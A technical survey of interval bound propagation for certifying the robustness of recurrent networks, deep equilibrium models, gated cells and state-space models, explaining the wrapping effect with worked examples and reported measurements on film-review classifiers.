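# Interval bounds through repeated updates in recurrent networks and deep equilibrium models

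## Boxes, recurrent updates and equilibrium layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's output when its input may vary within a known range. It starts from a box, a set that gives each coordinate its own lower and upper limit, independent of the others. It passes the box through the network one operation at a time, and after each operation it keeps only a box that contains the possible results. The last box contains every output the network can produce, and usually some that it cannot. IBP takes little more computation than running the network, and researchers use it both to prove properties of trained networks and to train networks whose properties are easier to prove. When a network applies the same update repeatedly, however, the box can grow without limit even though the values inside the network stay bounded. This can happen in recurrent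 networks, which repeat an update along a sequence, and in deep equilibrium models, which repeat one while solving for their output.

### Robustness and certificates

A classifier maps an input vector x to one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Small, carefully chosen changes to x can flip that prediction. A robustness guarantee covers a specified set of changes, usually those that move each coordinate of x independently by at most ε. If x holds pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then ε = 8/255 allows each pixel value to shift by up to eight brightness levels. The allowed inputs form a box with centre x and radius ε, where the radius is half the box's width in each coordinate. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) counts a network as robust at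 x if it assigns the true label to every input in this box.

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, using handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, a standard gradient-based attack ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. Exhaustive search found an image that the network classified as a two. A proof has to cover every allowed input, so it must account for the reachable set, which is all the values that the logits or a hidden state can take given those inputs. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recall in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that finding the exact worst case over this set is NP-hard. Many verifiers therefore use a larger set that is easier to handle.

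The larger set is a sound bound if it contains the whole reachable set. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) also applies the term to verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. IBP is sound and incomplete. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) defines a box of logits as certifying the label y if it contains the logits of every allowed input, all its limits are finite, and the lower limit for y is above the upper limit for every other class. A failed test is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable there or the box may be too big.

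Soundness in this sense applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose predictions depend on such differences in the order or precision of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tried. Xie and Alanwar therefore use "sound" and "certificate" only for the network in real arithmetic, not for a deployed copy that runs in single precision.

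### The box rule

Take a box with centre c and radius r, both vectors, and an affine layer that maps h to Wh + b. Any point of the box has the form c + δ with |δⱼ| ≤ rⱼ for each coordinate j, and its image is Wc + b + Wδ. Coordinate i of Wδ is the sum of Wᵢⱼδⱼ over all j. That sum is largest when every δⱼ has its full size and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, which gives the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. So the smallest box around the image has

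centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with the absolute value of each entry in its place. Activation functions are easier still. If σ acts on each coordinate separately and is increasing, like tanh, the sigmoid or ReLU (which returns v when v is positive and 0 otherwise), one applies σ to the lower limit and to the upper limit. Gowal and colleagues use exactly these two rules, which come from the much older field of interval arithmetic.

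Here is an example with two inputs and two neurons. Let x have centre (1, 2), let ε = 0.1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Before the activation, the centre is (0.1, 2) and the radius is (0.2 + 0.1, 0.1 + 0.1) = (0.3, 0.2), so the limits are [−0.2, 0.4] and [1.8, 2.2]. ReLU cuts the first interval to [0, 0.4] and leaves the second unchanged. Each of these four limits is attained by some allowed input, so the bounds on each coordinate are exact. But the box also contains points that no allowed input can produce, such as the corner (0.4, 2.2), because h₁ reaches 0.4 only at x = (1.1, 1.9), where h₂ is 2.0.

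Such corners can prevent the box from certifying a robust prediction. Suppose class A has logit h₂ and class B has logit 4h₁. At ε = 0.1, the box puts A at 1.8 or more and B at 1.6 or less, which certifies A. At ε = 0.12, A's lower bound is 1.76 and B's upper bound is 1.84, so the box no longer certifies A. Yet no allowed input changes the prediction until ε reaches about 0.133. The box fails earlier because it pairs the worst value of h₁ with the worst value of h₂, which no single input produces together.

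This loss can compound from layer to layer in a deep network, and the final box is often useless if training did not take the loss into account. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for the worst logits in the box, raising ε slowly from zero, and found that the weights adapt until the bound becomes fairly tight. Computing the bound takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. They measured certified error, the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or that the verifier cannot prove safe. On handwritten digits (MNIST) at ε = 0.3, they reduced it from 19.32% in earlier work to 8.05%, and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) at ε = 8/255, from 78.22% to 67.96%. An exact solver with a time limit produced these figures after training, so they reflect the robustness of the networks more than the tightness of the boxes.

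Tighter bounds than boxes exist, but Kaulen and colleagues report that the best methods for certified training still rely on IBP. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine IBP with the teaching signal of a second network, which they trained against attacks. Their certified accuracies at the same two settings correspond to certified errors of 6.02% and 64.16%. For ordinary ReLU networks, the CIFAR-10 figure has therefore changed by less than four points in eight years. The teacher networks on their own resist attacks well, but a leading verifier could not prove them robust on any of the first ten test inputs within a limit of 1,000 seconds.

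### Recurrent and equilibrium layers

A recurrent network reads a sequence of inputs and carries a hidden state h, a vector that it updates at every step:

h′ = σ(Wh + Ux + b).

Here h is the old state, h′ is the new state and x is the current input, while W, U and b are the same at every step. The box rule applies to this step unchanged. If h lies in a box with centre c and radius r, and each coordinate of x may change by up to ε, then Wh + Ux + b lies in a box with centre Wc + Ux + b and radius |W|r + |U|e, where e is the vector with ε in every place. Applying σ to the lower and upper limits of this box gives a box for h′, which is the starting point for the next step.

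Equilibrium layers came out of work on very deep networks for text. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from models that use the same weights in every layer. They observed that each further layer changed the hidden values less than the one before, and asked what the limit of the process was. Their deep equilibrium model (DEQ) dispenses with the stack and takes the limit itself as the output. In its simplest form the layer returns the vector z that solves

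z = σ(Wz + Ux + b).

A recurrent network that receives the same x at every step starts from z₀ = 0 and computes z₁, z₂ and so on by the rule zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wzₖ + Ux + b). Suppose these vectors converge to some z\*. The left side of the rule then converges to z\*, and the right side converges to σ(Wz\* + Ux + b) because σ is continuous, so z\* solves the equilibrium equation. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, note the same identity and trace it to the "attractor networks" of earlier decades.

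The assumption that the vectors approach a limit can fail, even with one ReLU neuron. The equation z = ReLU(2z + 1) has no solution. The equation z = ReLU(2z − 1) has two, z = 0 and z = 1, so the output of the layer is ambiguous. The equation z = ReLU(3 − 2z) has exactly one solution, z = 1, but repeated updates starting from 0 alternate between 0 and 3 forever. A solver that moves only a third of the way from the old value to the new one reaches 1 from 0 in a single step. Winston and Kolter constrain the weights to guarantee exactly one solution, in a model they call the monotone equilibrium network (monDEQ), and they also replace plain repetition with solvers that provably converge.

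*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists plain repetition alongside two faster root-finding methods, Anderson's and Broyden's. All of them stop when z and σ(Wz + Ux + b) agree to within a tolerance, or after a fixed number of iterations. The equation defines the output, so the choice of solver affects only the speed and accuracy of the computation. Training needs only the solution, not the steps that led to it, which saves memory; Bai and colleagues measured savings of up to 88%. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) applies the idea to larger models, training language models of up to 770 million parameters that refine their output by solving for an equilibrium.

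### When repetition settles

After k steps of the linear update h′ = Wh + u, where u is a constant vector, the starting state h₀ contributes Wᵏh₀ to h. Whether this contribution fades depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvalue is a factor by which W multiplies some vector without otherwise changing its direction (complex eigenvalues describe scaling combined with rotation). The powers Wᵏ shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, is below 1. In that case the starting state loses its influence, and h converges to u + Wu + W²u + …, which equals (I − W)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix.

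A matrix with spectral radius below 1 can still lengthen a vector in some steps. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has spectral radius 0.5, but it sends (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. Later steps shrink the vector. A nonlinear activation such as ReLU can also cause growth, because it can switch neurons off and change which weights affect the update. The matrix with rows (1.5, −2) and (1, −1.5) also has spectral radius 0.5, but while the second neuron is off, the first multiplies its own value by 1.5 at every step.

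Contraction is a stricter condition that also applies to nonlinear updates. A map f is a contraction if there is a number k below 1 such that, for any two points a and b, the distance between f(a) and f(b) is at most k times the distance between a and b. Under Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Stefan Banach stated in 1922, a contraction on vectors of real numbers has exactly one fixed point, meaning a point that it sends to itself, and repeating the map from any start converges to that point. There cannot be two fixed points, because f would have to move them closer together while leaving both where they are. Each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most k. For example, starting from 0, the update z′ = ReLU(0.5z + 1) gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, halving the distance to the fixed point 2 at every step. In general, σ(Wz + Ux + b) is a contraction in z if W shortens every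 vector by at least a fixed factor and the slope of σ stays between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU and tanh.

Trained networks sometimes come close to this behaviour without being constrained to do so. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study language models that repeatedly pass their hidden state through one shared block of layers. They report that the hidden states approach fixed points in one such model, Huginn, but not in another, Ouro. Such observations are not enough for a certificate, which must also hold for inputs that nobody has run.

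Updates are also repeated for different reasons in the two kinds of model. A recurrent network repeats its update over time, so each step brings a new input with its own perturbation, and the network actually reaches every state along the way. An equilibrium layer repeats its update to solve for its output, so there is a single input with a single perturbation, and the intermediate values are only steps towards the solution. The box arithmetic is the same in both cases, but its accuracy differs. For example, suppose the update is h′ = ReLU(x − 0.5h), with x anywhere between 2.7 and 3.3. Repeated box updates settle at [1.4, 2.6], which is called an interval fixed point because the box version of the update maps it to itself. This box is as small as possible for the recurrent network, since inputs that alternate between 3.3 and 2.7 drive the state towards 2.6 and 1.4 in turn. In the equilibrium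 layer, x keeps one value throughout, so the output is z = x/1.5, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The box is three times as wide as this range because each box step allows x to take a new value.

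## Why repeated boxes grow when the true set does not

For the recurrent update h′ = ReLU(x − 0.5h), repeated boxes gave the smallest possible limits, because the state had only one coordinate. With two or more coordinates this can fail badly. The boxes can grow without limit around states that never leave a small region. Nonlinear and gated cells bring further losses, which the next section takes up, but this one needs no activation function at all. It already appears in the linear update

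h′ = Wh + u,

where u may take any value in a fixed box at every step, independently of the other steps.

### The true radius and the computed radius

The centres of the boxes follow the ordinary update, so only the radii matter here, and all centres can be 0. Let r be the radius of the box for u, let the state start at 0, and write uₛ for the input at step s. After t steps the state is

uₜ + Wuₜ₋₁ + W²uₜ₋₂ + … + Wᵗ⁻¹u₁.

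The box rule holds for any matrix, so it also holds for Wᵏ. The term Wᵏu therefore has radius |Wᵏ|r, and some allowed input attains each limit. The inputs at different steps are independent, so all the terms can reach their worst values for a given coordinate at once. The tightest box around the true states therefore has radius

r + |W|r + |W²|r + … + |Wᵗ⁻¹|r.

IBP never forms the powers of W. At every step it multiplies the current radius by |W| and adds r, which gives

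r + |W|r + |W|²r + … + |W|ᵗ⁻¹r.

The two formulas differ only in whether the absolute value comes after or before the multiplication. Xie and Alanwar prove both, including for matrices that change from step to step.

Over two steps, neuron j can affect neuron i through any intermediate neuron p, and each route contributes WᵢₚWₚⱼ. These contributions keep their signs in W², so positive and negative ones can cancel, whereas |W|² sums their absolute values. Each entry of |W|² is therefore at least as large as the matching entry of |W²|, and the same holds for all higher powers.

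The true radius converges if the spectral radius of W is below 1, and the computed radius converges if ρ, the spectral radius of |W|, is below 1. If ρ is 1 or more and every coordinate of u has some width, the computed radius grows without limit. This is because |W| has no negative entries, so there is a nonzero vector v, also without negative entries, for which the v-weighted sum of the coordinates of |W|r is ρ times that of r. Each step therefore multiplies the weighted sum of the radii by at least 1 and then adds the same positive amount. The spectral radius of |W| is never below that of W but can be far above it, and the problem arises when the spectral radius of W is below 1 and ρ is above 1.

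### A state that turns and shrinks

In an example from Xie and Alanwar, W is 0.6 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). It turns every vector clockwise by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, about 0.85. The input is (½, ½)x, where x may take any value between −ε and ε at each step. Each input has length at most 0.71ε, and every later step multiplies the length of its effect by 0.85, so no state is longer than 0.71ε/(1 − 0.85), about 4.7ε.

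In units of ε, the true states after step one form a diagonal line segment from (−0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5). The smallest box around it is a square that reaches 0.5 in each direction. In step two, W first turns this square into a diamond with its corners on the axes, 0.6 from the origin, and the true states lie along its horizontal diagonal. A box's sides must be parallel to the axes, so IBP draws a new square around the diamond, with twice the diamond's area. This square reaches 0.6 in each direction, and adding the new input extends it to 1.1. The true states now fill a thin parallelogram, which also reaches 1.1 in the first coordinate but only 0.5 in the second.

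Every later step does the same. W multiplies the area of the old square by 0.72, and the new square doubles it. Together they multiply the area by 1.44 and the width by 1.2, which is also the spectral radius of |W|, whose entries are all 0.6. After t steps, the box has radius 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) in both coordinates.

| Steps | Tightest radius, first coordinate | Tightest radius, second coordinate | IBP radius, both coordinates |
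|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50ε | 0.50ε | 0.50ε |
| 2 | 1.10ε | 0.50ε | 1.10ε |
| 3 | 1.46ε | 0.86ε | 1.82ε |
| 5 | 1.72ε | 1.55ε | 3.72ε |
| 10 | 2.51ε | 2.10ε | 13.0ε |
| 50 | 3.03ε | 2.68ε | about 23,000ε |

A smaller perturbation only postpones the problem. To keep the computed radius below 0.1 at step 50, ε must be below about 0.000004, although the true states stay within that limit up to ε = 0.033.

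When W rotates by an angle θ and shrinks by a factor a, the spectral radius of |W| is a(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). A quarter turn adds no extra width to the boxes, because it maps upright boxes onto upright boxes. A 45-degree turn adds the most, a factor of √2 per update, so boxes can diverge once a exceeds about 0.71.

Some trained networks contain many such turns. Xie and Alanwar trained two small state-space models, which are recurrent networks with a linear state update, to classify film reviews. In these models, pairs of state coordinates turn and shrink as in the example. Xie and Alanwar let every coordinate of the word vectors vary by 10⁻⁸. IBP overstated the possible drop in the winning class's lead by a factor of about 10⁶⁵, compared with a first-order estimate of the true drop. With 1,024 or more words of neutral text in front of the review, the bound exceeded the range of double precision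 for almost every review. When they enclosed each pair of coordinates in a disk, which keeps its shape when it turns, the factor fell to between 5,200 and 6,200. The turning therefore caused most of the overstatement. The remaining factor is still large, but it hardly changed with the length of the text.

### Moore's rotating rectangle

Ramon Moore encountered this problem in the 1960s while using intervals to compute guaranteed error bounds for differential equations, and he wrote about it in 1965 and in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. *Practical aspects of interval computation* (Moore, 1968) describes the cause. Solutions that start in a rectangle fill some region a moment later, and the method has to enclose that region in a new rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. If the region is a rigidly rotating rectangle, the enclosing rectangles can become arbitrarily wide. This growth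 is now called the wrapping effect.

Moore's test problem was y₁′ = y₂ and y₂′ = −y₁, which turns the point (y₁, y₂) around the origin at one radian per unit of time. Rotation preserves distances, so an initial error stays the same size, but Moore's error bounds grew by a factor of 420 between time 3 and time 9. The formula above explains nearly all of this growth. A turn by a small angle θ multiplies the radius of a square by cos θ + sin θ, which is about 1 + θ, so many small turns that add up to 6 radians multiply it by about e⁶, or 403. Shorter steps increase the growth. A full turn widens the square by a factor of 16 in eight steps of 45 degrees and by a factor of about 535 in very many tiny steps.

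Papers on neural networks now commonly cite Arnold Neumaier's chapter on the wrapping effect in *Validation Numerics* (1993). Early work on the effect was mostly geometric. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods* (2001), Nedialkov and Jackson instead treated it as a question of numerical stability, which allowed them to study it through eigenvalues. In the same volume, Rudolf Lohner showed how widespread the effect is by finding it in difference equations, the solution of triangular linear systems and automatic differentiation. He also devised the best-known remedy, which changes the coordinates at every step.

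### How fast the boxes grow

A digital filter shows that two coordinates and ordinary-looking numbers are enough for spectacular growth. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies the filter

xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + 0.047(uₙ₋₂ + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ),

with x₀ = 0, x₁ between 1 and 1.1, and every u between 9.95 and 10.05. As a linear update, its state is the pair (xₙ₋₁, xₙ) and its matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−0.9, 1.8). The spectral radius of A is about 0.95. With random allowed inputs, the output rises to about 22, swings back and settles near 14.

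Subtracting an interval adds its width, so the minus sign in front of 0.9 becomes a plus when widths are computed. The spectral radius of |A| is about 2.2, so the interval for xₙ grows from 0.1 wide at step 1 to 117 at step 10 and about 10³³ at step 100. Revol also ran the filter separately from each combination of extreme values, with u constant over time, and the results stayed within about 1% of one another over the first ten steps. That check leaves out inputs that vary from step to step. Summing |Aᵏ| accounts for them and bounds the long-run width at about 0.57, or 4% of the output.

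Exact inputs would only delay this growth. Neumaier (2002) points out in *Taylor forms* that wrapping also magnifies the bounds on rounding errors, so a computation from exact data can end in a uselessly wide interval. If bounds grow by a factor of 2.2 per step, an error bound of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the precision of a standard computer number, exceeds 1 in fewer than 50 steps.

For linear updates, drawing boxes less often can prevent this growth. When the powers of W shrink to zero, the spectral radius of |Wᵏ| is below 1 for some k. Revol describes a method that finds such a k and applies k steps as a single matrix before drawing a new box. In the rotating example, k = 2 is enough, since two turns of 45 degrees make a quarter turn. The filter needs k = 10, at which point its state has made about half a turn and the spectral radius of |A¹⁰| is 0.78. This method does not work for a network with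 an activation function after every step, because k of its steps do not combine into one matrix.

In higher dimensions the growth per step can be much faster. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, consider random orthogonal matrices, which leave the lengths of vectors unchanged. Each row of such a matrix is a random vector of length 1. If the box has radius 1 in every coordinate, its new radius in coordinate i is the sum of the absolute values in row i. With n coordinates, that sum is close to √(2n/π) when n is large. The largest possible sum for a row of length 1 is √n, so the new radius is about 80% of the largest possible.

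For n = 100, a random rotation of a box makes the tightest box around it about 8 times as wide. Ten random rotations combine into a single random rotation, so the tightest box around the final set is still only about 8 times as wide as the first one. Drawing a new box after each rotation multiplies the width by 8 every time, for a total factor of about a billion. Krukowski and colleagues prove this for layers with different matrices, but the growth factor carries over to a recurrent network that uses one matrix at every step. Suppose W is a random orthogonal matrix times a factor a. The row sums of |W| are all close to a√(2n/π), and so is its spectral radius. The true states stay bounded for every a below 1, but for n = 100 the boxes stay bounded only if a is below about 0.125. With a that small, the network has little memory, because each step shrinks the previous state's contribution to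 less than about an eighth of its size.

### Loss within a single step

Wrapping is only one reason why boxes are too large. Neumaier traces overestimation in general to dependence, which means that a variable occurs more than once in a calculation and interval arithmetic treats the occurrences as unrelated. He uses "wrapping" only for overestimation that comes from long chains of nested operations, and regards it as mainly a problem of recurrent computations. Xie and Alanwar similarly distinguish two ways that IBP can lose precision. It can lose precision within a step, when its box for one update is larger than necessary, or across steps, when the tightest box at one step does not lead to the tightest box at the next.

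The update h′ = 0.5h + x − 0.9x, with x between −ε and ε, has only the first kind of loss. The input contributes 0.1x, but IBP treats x and 0.9x as unrelated and allows a contribution of up to 1.9ε. The true radius of h approaches 0.2ε, while the computed radius approaches 3.8ε and is 19 times too large at every step.

A linear update with a box for its input has only the second kind of loss. The box rule gives the smallest box around the image of the previous box at every step, yet the boxes can still diverge. In the rotating example, the input adds a little loss because its two coordinates are always equal, which a box cannot represent. If the coordinates varied independently, the tightest radius would level off at 3.93ε instead of 3.03ε and 2.68ε. All growth beyond 3.93ε comes from wrapping.

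The two losses need different fixes. Evaluating each step more carefully shrinks a constant factor but does not reduce a spectral radius of |W| that is above 1.

### When boxes lose nothing over time

The two sums from the beginning of the section also show when wrapping is absent. If every coordinate of u has some width, repeated boxes are as tight as possible at every step exactly when

|Wᵏ| = |W|ᵏ for every k.

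The proof uses the difference between the computed radius and the true one, which is the sum of (|W|ᵏ − |Wᵏ|)r over all k below t. These matrices have no negative entries and r is positive in every coordinate, so the sum is zero only if |W|ᵏ = |Wᵏ| for every such k. When the matrix changes from step to step, the same argument applies with products of successive matrices in place of powers.

Diagonal matrices satisfy the condition, even with negative entries, because each neuron feeds only itself and |wᵏ| = |w|ᵏ for any number w. Matrices without negative entries also satisfy it, because no terms cancel in their powers. Xie and Alanwar add a less obvious case, 0.4 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Storing −h₂ in place of h₂ makes all four weights 0.4 and mirrors the boxes without changing their widths. This matrix maps every box onto a line, so most of the new box is unreachable,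 but each of its limits is still exact.

Xie and Alanwar's proof shows that if W has no zero entries, boxes can avoid this extra growth only when some choice of sign changes gives all the weights the same sign. The rotating matrix fails this test. After two steps, its first neuron influences itself by 0.36 directly and by −0.36 through the second neuron. These effects cancel to 0, but the box calculation adds their magnitudes to get 0.72. Zero entries allow more exceptions, such as the quarter turn with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which only swaps the coordinates and flips one sign.

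A recurrent matrix in which every neuron feeds every other is very unlikely to meet the condition by chance. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign signs to the weights among ten neurons, only 2¹⁰ meet it.

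## Which recurrent layers keep box bounds small over time

For linear updates, repeated boxes stay tight exactly when |Wᵏ| = |W|ᵏ. Layers used in practice add activation functions, gates or weights that depend on the input. A bounded activation limits the size of the box, but the limit is often too large to be useful. In Mamba and a few related layers, each coordinate of the state affects only its own next value and the state does not affect the weights, so repeating the update adds no looseness of its own.

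### A ceiling is not a useful bound

The function tanh returns values between −1 and 1, so a box that passes through it at every step can never be wider than 2. Take the rotating matrix W again, 0.6 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and apply tanh after each step:

h′ = tanh(Wh + (½, ½)x), with x between −ε and ε.

Since tanh never increases the distance between two numbers, the true states still stay within about 4.7ε of the origin. The box has the same radius ν in both coordinates, and the box rule gives ν′ = tanh(1.2ν + 0.5ε). Near zero, tanh hardly changes a number, so a small radius grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step. Growth stops only at a radius of about 0.66, where tanh is flat enough to offset that factor. However small ε is, the box saturates, covering about two thirds of the range of tanh in each coordinate, and its final width barely depends on ε.

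ReLU has no upper limit, so it cannot impose such a ceiling. It does cut off negative values, which can help. Suppose a ReLU network has no bias, starts at h = 0 and receives inputs between −ε and ε. Every lower limit then stays at 0, and the upper limits follow

u′ = W⁺u + |U|e,

where W⁺ is W with its negative entries set to 0. If every entry of |U|e is positive, the upper limits grow without end exactly when the spectral radius of W⁺ is 1 or more. For the rotating matrix it is 0.6, so ReLU rescues that example. Larger networks are less fortunate. If W is a random orthogonal matrix with 100 coordinates times a factor a, about half its weights are positive, and the spectral radius of W⁺ is about 4a. The boxes diverge once a exceeds about 0.25, which is twice the limit without ReLU but still far below 1.

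### Gated cells

Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks carry a second vector, the cell state c, alongside h. At each step they compute, coordinate by coordinate,

c′ = f·c + i·g and h′ = o·tanh(c′).

The LSTM gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 and control how much the cell keeps, takes in and outputs. The candidate g lies between −1 and 1. All four depend on the previous hidden state h and the current input. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler and computes h′ = (1 − z)n + zh, where the gate z and the candidate n also depend on h.

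In both cells, the box for the hidden state h stays between −1 and 1. Xie and Alanwar prove that the box for the cell state c also stays bounded, because bounded inputs keep the forget gate f below a fixed number smaller than 1.

However, the old state appears several times in each formula. Repeating an input, as in x − 0.9x, makes the box too wide by a constant factor, but the error from repeating the state compounds with each step. For example, the update h′ = h − 0.7h multiplies the true radius by 0.3 at each step, but interval arithmetic applied to the formula as written multiplies the computed radius by 1.7.

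A small change in the state is multiplied at each update by the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of each new coordinate with respect to each old one. When one coordinate affects another by several routes, such as through the forget gate and through the candidate, J adds these effects with their signs, so they can partly cancel. Small box radii are multiplied by a matrix M that adds the absolute values of the effects. Every entry of M is therefore at least as large as the matching entry of |J|, and the box can grow even when J shrinks the actual perturbations.

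This can happen even when |J| contracts. In a two-unit GRU, Xie and Alanwar found a spectral radius of 0.61 for |J| and 1.61 for M. In an LSTM, the two radii can fall on opposite sides of 1 with only a single unit. Bounds on gated cells can thus lose more and more tightness inside each step, in addition to the wrapping that comes from multiplying matrices with mixed signs.

### A contracting LSTM with a wide box

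Wrapping alone can ruin the bounds for an LSTM. To prove this, Xie and Alanwar built a cell with two hidden units. Its biases fix the input and output gates at 0.9997 and the forget gate at 0.0003, and its candidate is tanh(Wh + (½, ½)x) with the rotating matrix W. The cell therefore nearly applies tanh twice to Wh + (½, ½)x.

When two runs of this layer receive the same inputs, the distance between them, in a suitable measure, shrinks by a factor of about 0.85 per step. If the inputs vary between −ε and ε, no two reachable values of h are more than about 9.3ε apart. Yet for every ε above 0, however small, the width of the box for h tends to at least 0.943, out of a possible 2. The box stays a single point only if ε is 0.

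Xie and Alanwar also ran the construction numerically. The last column below gives the range of one coordinate of h over 2,000 random input sequences, which is a lower bound on its true range.

| ε | Steps until the box is 0.47 wide | Box width after 400 steps | Range found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 14 | 0.961 | 0.034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 0.944 | 0.00036 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 0.943 | 0.0000036 |
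| 10⁻⁸ | 90 | 0.943 | 0.000000037 |

The number of steps grows like log(1/ε). Dividing ε by 100 adds only about 25 steps, because the box grows by a factor of nearly 1.2 per step and 1.2²⁵ is about 95. For any fixed number of steps, the box still shrinks to a point as ε goes to 0, so certificates remain possible for short sequences and tiny perturbations. The proof covers this one-layer LSTM, and there is no matching construction for a GRU.

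### Layers whose coordinates do not mix

State-space models such as Mamba update each coordinate of the state separately. Within a layer, every coordinate follows

h′ = ah + u, with a between 0 and 1.

The layer computes a and u from its inputs at the current position and a few earlier ones, never from h. Mamba uses a = e^(−αΔ), where α is a positive constant and Δ is a timescale that depends on the input. A large Δ makes the coordinate's old value decay quickly. In the real-valued version of S4D, an earlier state-space layer, a is a learned constant. The minGRU is a GRU that computes its gate z and candidate g from the input alone and updates the state by h′ = (1 − z)h + zg. All three layers have a diagonal transition matrix with no negative entries.

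Suppose IBP has already found intervals for a and u at every step. Xie and Alanwar prove that the exact interval rules then give the tightest possible box for the state at every later step, provided that a and u can take any values in their intervals independently. The proof is by induction. The state starts at 0, so it attains both of its initial limits. If some choice of coefficients brings the state to its upper or lower limit at one step, then one more allowed choice of a and u brings it to the next limit. Every limit is therefore attainable, so repeated updates don't make the box looser than necessary. Since a stays below 1, the boxes also settle when the intervals for a and u repeat.

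As with fixed matrices, the property still holds when a is negative or when the layer mixes coordinates with nonnegative weights, but not when state-space models with complex weights rotate pairs of coordinates.

Interval bounds can be loose when a and u depend on each other. In a minGRU, let g = 1, let h start at 1 and let z lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h′ = (1 − z) + z = 1, so the true state never moves. IBP computes the interval [0.4, 0.6] for both a = 1 − z and u = z, and treats them as independent. Its first box for the new state is [0.8, 1.2], and repeated boxes settle at [0.67, 1.5]. These bounds are exact for independent coefficients but far too wide for the actual layer, in which a and u always add up to 1. The error levels off, whereas in the contracting LSTM a tiny error grows until the box saturates. Xie and Alanwar show that in Mamba the overestimate from this gate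 effect grows relative to the true sensitivity as a coordinate forgets more slowly.

Stacking layers weakens the guarantee further. A change to one word alters the first layer's state at many later positions, and each of these states affects the second layer's coefficients. IBP treats their effects as independent even where they cancel. Xie and Alanwar give a two-layer example in which the resulting overestimate grows in proportion to the distance from the perturbed word. They also prove that, for small enough ε, the radius of every box in a stack is at most a constant times ε, and that the constant does not depend on sequence length. But the constant can be extremely large, so the theory does not predict how boxes behave in a trained stack at ordinary lengths.

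### Measurements on film reviews

Xie and Alanwar ran the same film-review test on ten models with nonnegative diagonal transitions as on their two rotating models. Each model had two layers of width 64. The test used 200 IMDB reviews, preceded by up to 4,096 tokens of licence text. The table gives the median looseness at a perturbation of ε = 10⁻⁸, where looseness is the factor by which IBP overstates the possible drop in the winning class's lead. It also gives the range over three training runs for every model except the last.

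| Model | Looseness after 256 tokens | Looseness after 4,096 tokens | Reviews certified after 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued S4D | 630–858 | 520–906 | 91–92.5% |
| minGRU | 22,300–25,900 | 20,700–24,500 | 89.5–90.5% |
| Mamba | 42,600–139,000 | 29,500–130,000 | 86.5–93.5% |
| Mamba reading bytes | 82,400 | 66,200 | 86% |

Increasing the context length sixteenfold multiplied each model's median looseness by only 0.69 to 1.06, but the medians ranged from 508 to 178,000 across all models and context lengths. The shares of certified reviews are high because ε is small. When words could be replaced with synonyms, IBP certified no reviews for any of the word-level models in the table. The Mamba models were still about 50% accurate under attack, so their true robustness to synonyms is between 0% and about 50%.

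Training with an IBP penalty reduced the looseness to between 1.65 and 2.01 in the four recurrent models that Xie and Alanwar trained with it, and the looseness again changed little over the context. These models classified 77 to 80% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85 to 90% for word-level models of the same kinds after ordinary training.

Xie and Alanwar registered a prediction in advance that, for LSTMs and GRUs, looseness would grow at least tenfold between 256 and 4,096 tokens or the bound would become infinite on at least half of the reviews. Neither happened. Looseness changed by factors of 0.44 to 1.03, because the boxes had already saturated within the review itself, even at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and extra context could not make them much looser. IBP certified no review for any gated model at any context length. After a trial run on a few reviews, the researchers had added a criterion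 that saturated boxes would meet, but they do not count meeting it as a confirmed prediction.

In a separate experiment, Xie and Alanwar measured the growth directly, and the results matched the predictions. They compared the long-run growth rate of small true changes with that of box radii, in nats per token, where a rate of s means multiplication by eˢ at each token. In every layer of the gated models, the median true rate was between −0.19 and −0.0035, while the median interval rate was between 0.16 and 0.84. At these median rates, boxes grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per token while the true changes shrank. The true changes shrank only slowly in the LSTMs, and in the first layer of one LSTM, about a quarter of the reviews had a slightly positive true rate.

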